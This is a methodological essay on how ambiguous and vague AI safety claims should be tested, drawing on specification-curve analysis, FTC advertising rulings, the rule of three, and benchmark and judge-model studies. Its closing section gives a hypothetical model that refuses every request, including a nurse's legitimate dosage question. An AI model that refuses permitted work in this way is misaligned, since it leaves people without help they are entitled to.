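When results split like this, Steegen et al. say that researchers can argue that one choice is better than the others, but should reserve judgement if they have no strong argument. Researchers can also repair the study so that the problem does not recur. A clearer answer option would have cut the number of analyses from 120 to 40 in the first study and from 210 to 70 in the second.

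A related method, specification-curve analysis, arranges the results of all reasonable analyses by size and marks the choices behind each. In *Specification Curve* (2015), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson applied it to a study that found that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They identified 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data. The estimated effect of a feminine name ranged from 1 fewer death to 12 more, and most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of the analyses supported the finding.

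Researchers still routinely face such choices. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, that the choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical rationale.

Readings of a claim are only partly like analyses of a dataset. Two analyses of the hurricane data are usually two attempts to measure the same effect, so it makes sense to ask what the whole set shows. Simonsohn and colleagues do this by shuffling the names among the hurricanes, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and rerunning all 1,728 analyses. They repeat this many times to see how unusual the real set of results is. But harmful answers per request and harmful answers in total are different quantities. If B does better on one and worse on the other, the tester should report the two verdicts separately rather than call "B is safer" half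 true.

### "The Safe Tire"

American advertising law holds sellers to every meaning that reasonable buyers find in their claims. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, set out its policy in a letter to Congress. When a claim conveys several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the FTC (1983) wrote, "the seller is liable for the misleading interpretation". The seller is liable even if another meaning is true or the main message is accurate. An earlier court ruling, *Continental Wax Corporation v. FTC*, had likewise allowed the agency to read a statement against the advertiser if it had both a truthful and a misleading interpretation.

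The policy also helps decide which readings count. The FTC presumes a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. Other readings count if a significant minority of reasonable consumers would take them, but eccentric readings do not. A baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a seller addresses a particular group, such as children, the terminally ill or doctors, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. The false meaning must also be likely to affect what people buy or do, and the FTC presumes that this is true of safety claims.

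In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1973), the Sixth Circuit applied this kind of reasoning to a safety claim. In 1967 and 1968 Firestone advertised "The Safe Tire" and promised that buyers would get a safe tyre however little they paid. The company and the FTC agreed that Firestone had used the best manufacturing and inspection methods known to the industry, but that no known method could guarantee that every tyre was free of defects.

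Firestone took its advertisement to mean that the company had done everything humanly and technically possible to avoid selling defective tyres, and the agreed facts supported that claim. But in Firestone's own survey, 15.3% of tyre buyers took it to mean that every tyre was absolutely safe however people used it, or that every tyre was free of defects. Both claims were false. The court upheld the FTC's order against the slogan and said it would hardly have overturned the finding of deception even if the figure had been 10%.

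The FTC did not have to establish what "safe" meant in the advertisement, and more tests on tyres would not have helped Firestone. Patent judges, by contrast, reject a claim when skilled readers cannot tell which meaning applies. Both rules give the author a reason to write clearly. Without such a rule, testing every reading could reward ambiguous writing, because developers could leave outsiders to test extra readings that a phrase like "per request" would have ruled out.

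A second Firestone advertisement claimed that a wide tyre would "stop 25% quicker". In ten test runs on wet, smooth concrete at 15 miles an hour, the wide tyre stopped in an average of 53.2 feet, 29.8% less than the 75.8 feet for a standard tyre. The FTC took the advertisement to cover all roads and all weather, and objected that Firestone had tested only one surface. The judges said they were "by no means sure" that the claim was false, but they upheld the order because Firestone lacked the evidence for such a broad claim.

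A tester would record that broad reading as open, not as failed. The FTC had reason to be stricter, because drivers cannot run such tests themselves and must rely on the manufacturer. After a mixed result, a seller may therefore have to change the advertisement, while a tester only has to report which readings passed, which failed and which remain untested.

### Eight readings of one sentence

The number of readings grows quickly when several words in a sentence have more than one. Consider the claim "the model is safe in deployment", with two readings for each of three words:

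- "Model" may mean the trained network alone, or the network together with the filters that the developer runs around it.
- "Safe" may mean that it will not help criminals, or that it will not take harmful actions of its own, such as deleting a customer's files.
- "Deployment" may mean use in the developer's own chatbot, or use in any product, including that chatbot.

A claim containing three words with two readings each can be read in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. Five words with three readings each would give 243. If a team needs a month for each test, even eight tests take eight months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

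Running more tests also creates more chances for error. Suppose the claim is true on all eight readings, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one test fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. A tester who will assert the claim only if it passes on every reading therefore needs more reliable tests than one who checks a single reading.

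Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample of the analyses when a specification curve would be too large to compute. A sample works for describing the general pattern of 1,728 similar results, but it is risky for a safety claim because the tester may skip the reading on which the claim fails.

A long list can still omit the reading that matters most. None of the eight covers an honest user who follows bad medical advice from the chatbot, because she is not a criminal and the model has only answered her question. Saying that the model passed "on these eight readings" would at least let her see what is missing, whereas "on every reading" would mislead her. Steegen et al. accept that deciding which options are reasonable is subjective, but argue that reporting a single option is much more misleading. Simonsohn and colleagues add that competent researchers will make different lists,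 and that publishing every result on each list shows whether they disagree about which options are reasonable or have merely reported different results. For a claim addressed to the public, a survey like Firestone's is a good way to find readings the tester did not think of.

### Testing the strongest reading

Testing only the strongest reading, the one that implies all the others, requires fewer tests. "Stops 25% quicker on every surface" implies "stops 25% quicker on wet concrete", so a tyre that passes on the first reading does not need a separate test on the second.

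If the unfiltered network will not help criminals in any product, then it will not help them in the developer's own chatbot or with filters added, assuming that filters never make matters worse. One test can therefore establish four of the eight readings. A second test, of whether the unfiltered network takes harmful actions of its own in any product, can establish the other four.

Testing the strongest reading first saves work only if the claim passes. If the unfiltered network helps criminals, the filtered one may still refuse, so the tester has to test the weaker readings too. A tester who expects the claim to fail should start with the weakest reading about criminals, which concerns the filtered network in the developer's own chatbot. If the claim fails on that reading, it fails on all four readings about criminals.

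The strongest reading may also be one that no product could satisfy. Everyone in the Firestone case agreed that no manufacturer could guarantee a perfect tyre, so "every tyre is free of defects" would have failed for any company. That failure shows that the seller should qualify the claim, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between two brands. For that, the buyer needs the strongest reading that some tyres meet and others don't.

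Often no single reading implies the others. A model that refuses every criminal may still delete a customer's files, and one that never acts on its own may still help a criminal. Neither reading of "safe" guarantees the other, so the eight claims require at least two tests. The two readings of "B is safer than A" are also independent, since B could also have the higher rate and the lower total if it received few enough requests. A tester who can check only one reading still has to choose which one.

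## The case for testing vague claims on clear cases

A vague claim needs less preparation than an ambiguous one. Either reading of "model B is safer than model A" can be true while the other is false, so a tester can't infer from a pass on one whether the claim passes on the other. The possible cut-offs for a vague word usually run from loose to strict, and a claim that is true at a strict cut-off is also true at every looser one. Supporters of testing on clear cases conclude that a tester can take a vague claim as it stands, and needs to choose a cut-off only if the result is borderline and a decision depends on which side it falls.

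Suppose a developer says that its model "rarely gives harmful answers". Everyone agrees on what counts as harmful and that the rate is per request, and reasonable people would draw the line for "rarely" somewhere between 1 answer in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If testers find that 1 answer in 5 is harmful, the claim is false wherever in that range the line falls. If they find 1 in a million, it is true. A result of 1 in 250 is borderline, but that does not always matter. A hospital whose present chatbot gives 1 harmful answer in 50 can see that the new model would be an improvement without deciding whether 1 in 250 is rare. An official whose rules allow only models that "rarely" give harmful answers does have to decide, and she cannot settle the question by learning more about the model.

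Cut-offs line up like this only along a single scale. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, words such as "good" and "intelligent" are also vague about which qualities count and how to weigh them. "Safer" seems to be similar. A model that leaks less private data than its predecessor but gives bad medical advice more often is safer on some weightings and less safe on others, however large the differences are. So a model is clearly safer than its predecessor only if it is at least as good on every quality that matters.

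The encyclopedia treats vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because a vague word has many possible precise interpretations, whereas Sorensen distinguishes the two. Testers don't need to settle this dispute. The encyclopedia notes that the interpretations of "tall" are close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", while those of "bat" are usually unrelated. Because the interpretations of a vague word are close together, a tester can check the loosest and strictest cut-offs and skip those in between.

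### Popper on precision

Popper supported this view, even though he wanted scientists to lay down criteria of refutation beforehand. In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he advised that "one should never try to be more precise than the problem situation demands". He thought that precision for its own sake usually makes a statement less clear and wastes effort on preliminaries. He valued clarity in itself, but precision only as a means to some other end, usually a theory that is easier to test. For example, two rival theories may make such similar predictions that only finer measurements can separate them.

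Popper's two demands are compatible. He measured how much a theory tells us by how much it prohibits, and "rarely" clearly prohibits a rate of 1 in 5. A tester can specify in advance that this rate would refute the claim, and leave 1 in 250 open. If the developer replaces "rarely" with "fewer than 1 in 1,000", the claim also prohibits 1 in 250. The extra precision is useful if someone disputes results in that range, but otherwise it only leads to argument about whether 1 in 1,000 is the right number.

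Popper's advice is part of a wider attack on philosophers who argue about words, but he accepted that changing one word can completely change what a statement means. So a tester who follows his advice can draw only the lines she needs, but she still has to ask which meaning of "safe" the developer had in mind.

A vague claim can also give information about results it does not clearly rule out. The encyclopedia describes an account on which hearing that somebody is tall rules out no height but makes greater heights more probable than before. The same calculation works for "rarely". Suppose a listener thinks three harm rates are equally likely: 1 in 10, 1 in 250 and 1 in 10,000. She also thinks an honest developer would never call the first rate rare, would call the second rare half the time and would always call the third rare. After hearing "rarely", she should give the three rates probabilities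 of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. She can now rule out the highest rate and consider the lowest twice as probable as before, although the probability of the borderline rate has not changed.

### A result on the borderline

Suppose testers count 12 harmful answers in 3,000 requests (1 in 250), and all agree that this is a borderline case of "rarely". Philosophers of vagueness disagree about what the testers should say about the claim. Sorensen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main theories.

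Epistemicists hold that the claim is either true or false, because "rarely" has a sharp boundary that nobody can locate. On their view, the testers should report that they do not know which. Supervaluationists say that the claim is neither true nor false, because it is true at some acceptable cut-offs and false at others. They would still let the testers assert "if this model rarely gives harmful answers, then a model with a lower rate rarely does too", because that is true at every cut-off. Degree theorists say that the claim is partly true, perhaps to degree 0.6, and would be truer if the rate were 1 in 400.

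All three theories imply that if the rate is about 1 in 250, a better estimate of it will not settle the matter. They also give the same answer for 1 in 5 and for 1 in a million, so a tester with a clear result can ignore the dispute. None of them determines whether the official should approve the model, because that depends on a decision about where to draw the line.

### Carnap's criteria and a rule from aviation

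The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a vague concept with a more exact one "explication". In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he required the new concept to have exact rules of use, stay close to existing usage, and be fruitful and simple. The last three are much the same standards that Sorensen sets for a cut-off. For Carnap, an empirical concept was fruitful if it helped scientists state general laws, and simplicity mattered only after the other three requirements.

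Zoologists' concept of a fish meets these standards well. It excludes whales, which people used to call fish, but the remaining animals have far more in common, so zoologists can say more that is true of all of them. Carnap also wanted people to identify the old concept before replacing it, for instance by saying whether "salt" meant the household kind or the chemist's much larger class. In this report's terms, that means choosing a reading of a claim before setting a cut-off.

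For example, American and European rules for large passenger aircraft require any failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), puts this at a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

European guidance explains where such a figure comes from. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident from operational or airframe causes per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them.

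The figure does well on Carnap's criteria. It keeps the clear cases of "extremely improbable", it is simple, and engineers can use it to calculate how many backup systems a design needs.

### How people read "likely" and "unlikely"

Testing on clear cases assumes that people broadly agree on which cases are clear. Psychologists have tested this for words that express probability. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues showed people pairs of spinners, each a disc with a coloured area whose size represented a probability. Participants judged how much better a word such as "doubtful" or "likely" described one spinner than the other. From these judgements, the researchers derived a curve for each person and word, showing how well the word fitted each probability on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (definitely).

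In a separate task, the same people judged which of two words better described a single spinner, and their curves predicted these choices well. So a vague word can have a stable, measurable meaning for one person, with clear cases and borderline ones. But the curves differed greatly between people, so a clear case for one person could be borderline for another.

These differences matter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which uses a fixed set of phrases for probabilities in its reports. "Very likely" means above 90%, for example, and "very unlikely" means below 10%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, tested these phrases on more than 11,000 volunteers in 24 countries and 17 languages. The volunteers read eight sentences from an IPCC report and gave the probability they thought each one conveyed.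 Some could consult the panel's table of definitions, while others saw the numerical range printed beside each phrase.

People who had only the phrases and the table gave answers much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Printing the range in the sentence brought answers closer to the definitions and helped people distinguish the phrases more clearly. This pattern held across countries and languages. Some of the remaining gap may reflect doubts about the forecasts, because a volunteer who distrusts climate science might give a low number however well she understands the phrase.

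These results weaken the case for leaving vague words as they are when a claim has a wide audience. An event with a probability of 85% is clearly "very likely" to someone who takes that phrase to mean 70%, but it doesn't meet the panel's definition. Readers can disagree in the same way about a risk word such as "low" when a developer publishes it without a range. The developer can easily fix this and keep the word by adding a range, but the range has to appear beside the word because few readers seem to make good use of a table printed elsewhere.

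### What a cut-off buys

Suppose the developer now replaces "rarely gives harmful answers" with "gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 request in 1,000". A tester can then work out how many requests she needs. If the true rate of harmful answers is *p*, the chance of getting none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

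(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To get the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

She could have run the same trials on the vague claim, but they would have shown less. About 300 clean trials would satisfy people who put the limit for "rarely" at 1 in 100, but if others put it at 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 to satisfy everyone. Agreeing on 1 in 1,000 reduces the number needed to about 3,000.

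A cut-off also changes what an unclear result means. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the tester would see three failures in 3,000 trials on average, and seven or more only about 3% of the time. Seven or more failures are good evidence against the claim, and no failures are good evidence for it. One to six failures leave the claim undecided, but this is a relative borderline case in Sorensen's sense, and a bigger test can settle it. For instance, a plan that allows for one failure needs about 4,750 trials to give the same upper bound.

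A cut-off of 1 failure in 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary. Models with failure rates of 1 in 990 and 1 in 1,010 get opposite verdicts, though no user would notice the difference. Passing is also harder than the cut-off suggests. A model whose true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

Trials can also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. With ten prompts to a template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1.9. The tester's 3,000 prompts would then be equivalent to about 1,600 independent ones. The bound also applies only to requests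 like those in the test. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send.

A precise limit can still have two readings. Kaur gives an example from the AI company Anthropic, which reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led its model Claude 2 to produce a response worse than a standard refusal. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. The figures give a rate per prompt of 1.2%, but not the rate per response, which is what a user would experience. Anyone who promises "fewer than 1 in 1,000" has to specify whether the limit applies to prompts or to responses.

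No practical number of failure-free trials can show that a failure is extremely rare. By the rule of three, an aircraft would have to fly for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to show that the failure is "extremely improbable". Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components and the number of backups.

### The claims ladder

Kaur's preprint also has a "claims ladder", which gives the number of clean, independent trials that a developer needs for claims of different strength. The weakest claim is an upper bound, which any number of clean trials will support. A run of 520, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, shows that the rate is probably no higher than 1 in 174. The stronger claims depend on the harm rate that the developer wants to rule out:

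| What a clean run achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds that the model is acceptable | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Keeps the chance of passing a model with this harm rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Multiplies the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Multiplies the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The 5% row is the rule of three, with 2,995 in place of the rounded 3,000. The other rows compare a model that has the harm rate at the top of the column with an "acceptable" model that has half that rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a run of 3,000 trials will be clean 5% of the time for the worse model and 22% for the better one, so a clean run favours the better model by only about 4.5 to 1. The tester needs roughly 4,600 trials to reach 10 to 1.

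The two calculations are equally correct, but they suit different claims. The rule of three suits a promise that the rate is below a limit, while Kaur's odds suit a claim that one of two specific rates is the true one. Kaur's odds depend heavily on the second rate. If the acceptable model had a rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 2,000, the same 3,000 clean trials would favour it by about 15 to 1.

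How far the odds must move depends on what is at stake. An official who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should require odds of 100 to 1 that the model is safe. At 1 in 1,000, reaching those odds takes 9,204 clean trials. "Enough evidence" is therefore also a vague phrase, and someone may have to make it precise to reach a decision.

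Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical maximum. Even then, a run with no failures could not double the odds that the model is good for harms rarer than about 1 in 72,000. This limit applies to fixed lists of prompts, but a single failed attack by skilled experts can favour the good model by 9 to 1, as it did with the hackers who tried to steal the weights. It is hard to know how often such experts would break a good model and a bad one, and Kaur's percentages are only illustrations.

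### Strict and lenient labels

To count harmful answers, somebody has to classify them, and some will be borderline cases of "harmful". Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, dealt with such cases by publishing two sets of labels. They studied how well language models can judge whether AI agents, which act by using tools such as email or a web browser, behaved safely. Their benchmark, ASSEBench, contains records of agents at work, which human experts labelled safe or unsafe and flagged if the right label was unclear. Luo and colleagues call the flagged records "ambiguous", though most are probably borderline cases of "unsafe".

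The benchmark has a strict and a lenient version for 1,476 records about safety. The experts rejudged the flagged records by the matching standard for each version. The other records kept their original labels, so any difference between the versions comes from the flagged records.

Two automated judges ranked in opposite order on the strict and lenient labels. On the strict labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the experts on 83% of records and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on 68%. On the lenient labels, Claude agreed on 74% and Gemini on 83%. Someone choosing an automated judge therefore has to decide how strict it should be. A single accuracy score would have hidden that decision, because each model scores higher when the experts' labels match how strictly it judges.

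Luo and colleagues also gave the judges worked examples from the same version of the benchmark, each with the experts' label and an explanation. Gemini then scored 91% on both versions. It apparently inferred from the examples where the experts had drawn the line, without anyone specifying a numerical threshold.

This problem is less common than ASSEBench suggests, because the benchmark's designers deliberately kept as many flagged records as they could. Some unclear cases may also need more information rather than a cut-off. Luo and colleagues mention an agent that groups customers by browsing habits for a marketing campaign, which may violate their privacy, depending on whether they consented. Knowing whether they consented would largely settle that case, so a tester should look for such facts before choosing between strict and lenient labels.

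### When most verdicts are unclear

Testing on clear cases works badly if there are few of them. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five popular test suites on 26 language models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In four of the suites, each answer scored 0 if harmful, 0.5 if ambiguous or 1 if safe. The table shows the results for three of the models on HarmBench, a suite of 400 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of harmful answers, first with every ambiguous answer counted as safe and then with every one counted as harmful.

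| Model | Harmful | Ambiguous | Safe | Possible harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13% | 10% | 77% | 13% to 23% |
| Danube2 1.8B | 51% | 34% | 14% | 51% to 85% |
| GPT-2 Small | 1% | 86% | 13% | 1% to 87% |

Qwen gave fewer harmful answers than Danube2 however we treat the ambiguous ones, so we can compare the two without choosing a cut-off. GPT-2 Small looks safer than Qwen if ambiguous answers count as safe, but far more dangerous if they count as harmful. The usual practice of scoring each ambiguous answer as 0.5 and averaging the scores hides this difference. Shaik and colleagues found that the models' rankings on HarmBench changed substantially when they treated the ambiguous answers differently. The rankings hardly changed on Simple Safety Tests, a suite of 100 short and obviously dangerous requests with few ambiguous answers.

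However, many of the answers labelled ambiguous are gibberish or irrelevant replies rather than borderline cases of harm. GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, often could not produce a coherent answer. A sharper definition of "harmful" would not help with these replies, so a tester should count them separately as failures to answer. Larger models produce far fewer of them. Shaik and colleagues recommend reporting the share of ambiguous answers alongside any average.

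They also had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the same answers from 16 of the small models. On HarmBench, the two judges disagreed about 25% of the answers. In most of these disagreements, only one judge said "ambiguous". The judges contradicted each other, with one saying "harmful" and the other "safe", on only 4% of all answers. We would expect this pattern if judges agree about clear cases and differ over borderline ones. But on Simple Safety Tests, contradictions were more common (11% of answers) than cases where only one judge said "ambiguous" (8%). An answer may therefore seem clear only because the tester used a single judge.

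## The case for leaving contested terms open

A developer can waste a month choosing a reading or a cut-off that nobody needed. Some philosophers and computer scientists think fixing a term too early can do worse damage. It can exclude what people wanted to study, hide a value judgement, or give the choice to someone who never has to answer for it.

All three can happen in a single test. Suppose a developer defines an "unsafe" answer as one that gives instructions for a crime, and its testers label 10,000 conversations by that definition. In one of them, a chatbot repeatedly agrees with a lonely man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him. It never explains how to commit a crime, so the tester labels the conversation safe. The definition excludes a harm its author did not foresee. That exclusion is in effect a judgement about what matters, but readers of the results see only a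 percentage of unsafe answers. The definition's author may also be an engineer whom neither the man nor his neighbours could question.

### Premature definition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett warned of the "heartbreak of premature definition". He held that we can often predict what something will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. For example, we can predict many of a chess computer's moves by assuming it wants to win. Some critics insisted that he define "mind" or "belief" first. He refused because he wanted to find out how far the method worked before deciding which things really have minds.

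Dennett could wait to define "mind" because he had another way to check his progress. A prediction about the next chess move succeeds or fails whatever the word means. Carnap's example of the fish is similar, since zoologists had to study whales before they could know that excluding them from "fish" would make the concept more useful. Leaving the main term undefined is harder to justify when an inquiry has no such check.

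A tester can leave a term open and still ask clear questions. In the game of twenty questions, a good player asks "Is it a person?" before "Is it Ringo Starr?" The first question is broader, but its answer is just as clear. A tester reading the lonely man's conversation could ask whether it left anyone worse off, without first listing the ways a chatbot can harm people. Because that question is general, it covers harms that nobody has listed yet.

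### Essentially contested concepts

Dennett expected definitions to come later, but Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that some words will never have an agreed definition, and that the people arguing about them need not be confused. His examples include art, social justice and democracy. Some people think democracy is mainly the majority's power to choose and remove governments, others an equal chance for everyone to reach high office, and others continuous participation in politics.

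Gallie explained the idea with an imaginary sport resembling skittles. It has no points, referees or end of season, and "the champions" are whoever plays best. One team concentrates on speed and another on direction. Each team's supporters call their own team the true champions and try to win over the other supporters. Each side has good arguments, but no general principle can decide between them.

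People use a concept of this kind to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank differently by importance. What counts as the achievement can also change unpredictably with circumstances. In a footnote, Gallie described such concepts as liable to be ambiguous at first and as persistently vague. The usual remedies for ambiguity and vagueness do not end the dispute, because the parties disagree about which reading or cut-off people should choose.

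Gallie also considered the objection that the rival supporters in his example are talking about different things. If one group uses the word to mean fast bowling and the other to mean straight bowling, giving each meaning its own label would end the dispute. He answered with two more conditions, which separate a contested concept from a confused one. Everyone who uses the word must accept the authority of some original example, such as a team that all the later teams try to emulate. It must also be plausible that rivalry among these users develops the original example's achievement better than agreement would.

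"Safe" meets only some of these conditions. It is a word of praise, people rank privacy, health and crime prevention differently, and new products bring new hazards. But it is hard to name an AI system, or a tradition of building them, that everyone accepts as the original example of safety. Many disputes about the word are also much simpler than the ones Gallie described. For example, a dispute over which of two systems is safer may end once people distinguish "safer per request" from "safer in total". A dispute about whether a chatbot should discuss sex with a fifteen-year-old is closer to Gallie's kind, because the two sides would still disagree after explaining what they meant.

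For disputes of that second kind, Gallie thought that recognising a concept as contested should improve the argument, since each side would treat the rival use as a lasting source of criticism. But he defended the continued use of such concepts only under "very stringent conditions". The rivalry might ruin the activity it was supposed to improve, or do too much harm in other ways. This other harm is a serious concern for a product already on sale, because its users bear the risks while the argument continues.

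### Value capture

Even people who know that a word is contested may stop thinking about its meaning once they have a number. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbit counts. He uses the term "value capture" for cases in which someone with rich or half-formed values meets a simplified version of them, often a metric, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it to their own circumstances.

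His main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants often had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because some schools specialised in research, others in corporate law or helping poor communities. Afterwards most applicants seemed to want the "best" school, meaning the highest-ranked. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking and lost donations, and most gave the mission up.

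Nguyen accepts some uses of metrics. Someone who wants to feel fitter can aim for a daily number of steps, check after a few months whether she does feel fitter, and choose another target if she doesn't. She is using the number as a proxy and remains in control of it. Nguyen uses the term "application capture" for cases where people still describe their values as they did before but apply them only through the metric. For example, an academic may sincerely say that he cares about truth, yet judge each of his articles by how often it is cited.

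Warnings may not prevent this. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and competed to move up the ranking, although it carried no concrete reward. Readers may likewise repeat a developer's safety score without the careful definition printed beside it.

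### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss terms that, unlike metrics, have no written formula. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model applies only one interpretation of a word that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion in which people would normally argue about its meaning.

They divide the risks into three levels. At the level of process, people lose the chance to work out a meaning for themselves. A tutoring chatbot for *The Great Gatsby*, asked about the green light at the end of Daisy's dock, gave a single meaning for a symbol that readers have long argued over. At the level of output, the answer misrepresents the question. A school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to find library books that the law had banned for containing "sex acts", and a plain yes or no about a book like the Bible hides the fact that it is a borderline case. At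 the level of the ecosystem, one interpretation spreads. If researchers have a model label posts as "toxic", later studies may treat its labels as the truth about toxicity.

People and institutions also settle on one meaning all the time, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge. They think a model's choice is different because one system answers a huge number of questions, users tend to take its confident prose as final, and there is usually no named author to challenge and no procedure for appeal.

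One of their case studies concerns models used as judges, which grade answers against written instructions. OpenAI proposed using such a judge to detect political bias in ChatGPT. The instructions use terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage", which people with different politics understand differently. The judge has to apply some interpretation to produce a score, and readers cannot tell from the score which one it applied. Even if OpenAI defined every term, a judge that must label every answer would in effect set a cut-off for borderline cases.

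The paper collects and classifies examples, but it does not measure how often collapse happens or how much harm it does. The *Gatsby* example shows that a chatbot gave one interpretation, which a printed study guide might also have done. It does not show that students understood the novel less well as a result.

Even measured disagreement is hard to interpret. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which several judge models applied rules that Anthropic had written for training its own models. The judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios on what counts as humanity's benefit. That figure fits both the view of He and colleagues, that this is inconsistency better rules should remove, and the view of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, that reasonable people differ on the question. Rewording the rule and running each judge again would help to decide between them. A judge that reverses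 its own verdict is unreliable or facing a borderline case, but judges that each stay consistent and still disagree may be using different readings.

### Declared and hidden ambiguity

Social scientists who want more precise theories in their own fields accept part of this case. They agree that researchers exploring something new often cannot say exactly what their terms mean, and that loose terms may lead different people to try different ideas. But they want researchers to say which terms are unsettled, for example by writing "we have not decided whether 'harm' includes distress," so that others can help decide. A researcher who hides that a term is unsettled can quietly stretch or narrow the theory to fit whatever the data show.

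They also offer a simple model of why hidden ambiguity survives. Suppose an author gets 1 unit of credit when a precise claim succeeds, which happens 70% of the time, and nothing when it fails. An ambiguous claim always brings 0.6, because the author can fit it to any result. The precise claim brings more credit on average, 0.7, but if it takes 0.3 units of work and the ambiguous one takes 0.1, the author nets 0.4 from precision and 0.5 from ambiguity. Precision is the better choice only if the extra credit exceeds the extra work. The numbers are invented, but a safety team deciding how to word an announcement could face the same incentive.

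*Explaining ambiguity in scientific language* (2022) similarly concludes, from a synthesis of earlier research, that words with several meanings do substantial good and substantial harm in science, depending on context. For safety claims, the most important difference in context seems to be between exploring and giving a verdict. Testers looking for unknown hazards can use "unsafe" loosely, ask people to report anything that worries them and argue about the reports afterwards. An official who must approve or reject a model cannot be this loose, because if she leaves "safe" open, someone else, or perhaps a judge model, will later interpret it for her.

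The worry about ambiguity collapse supports choosing a reading openly before giving a verdict. The alternative is to let the judge abstain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which a model checks each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the post goes to the people who write the policy. This keeps borderline cases visible, but the policy writers still have to decide what to do with the post.

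### When "safe" means "refuses"

Many tests of chatbots count a model as safe if it refuses harmful requests. A refusal is usually easy to recognise, so testers can run thousands of requests, compare models and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. They could not do any of this without first giving "safe" a definite meaning.

The choice also left out a lot. Suppose testers send two models 1,000 requests from criminals and 1,000 similar-sounding requests from honest people, such as a nurse asking what dose of a painkiller is dangerous.

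| Model | Refuses criminals | Refuses honest people |
|---|---|---|
| C | 100% | 100% |
| D | 97% | 2% |

Judged only by how often it refuses criminals, C is the safer model, but it is useless, and the nurse may have needed the answer urgently. Adding the second column fixes that problem, but neither column covers a chatbot that gives a patient wrong advice, encourages a delusion or deletes a customer's files. Detecting refusals more accurately would not help, because the chosen reading of "safe" excludes these harms.

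In Nguyen's terms, the refusal rate is a proxy under control if the developer compares it with complaints and accident reports and changes the test when they diverge. It is a case of application capture if the staff say that safety means protecting people but approve every release based on the refusal rate. Publishing the result as "refused 97% of the criminal requests on our list" would at least let outsiders see what the test left out.

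### Who should choose the reading

The claimant knows best what it meant, and should say so. But that does not give it the right to decide which question a buyer or an official needs answered, and it has an interest in choosing the reading that its product passes. Testers often choose a reading because they already have a tool that measures it. They are better placed to spot readings that the claimant missed than to decide which one should count for the public.

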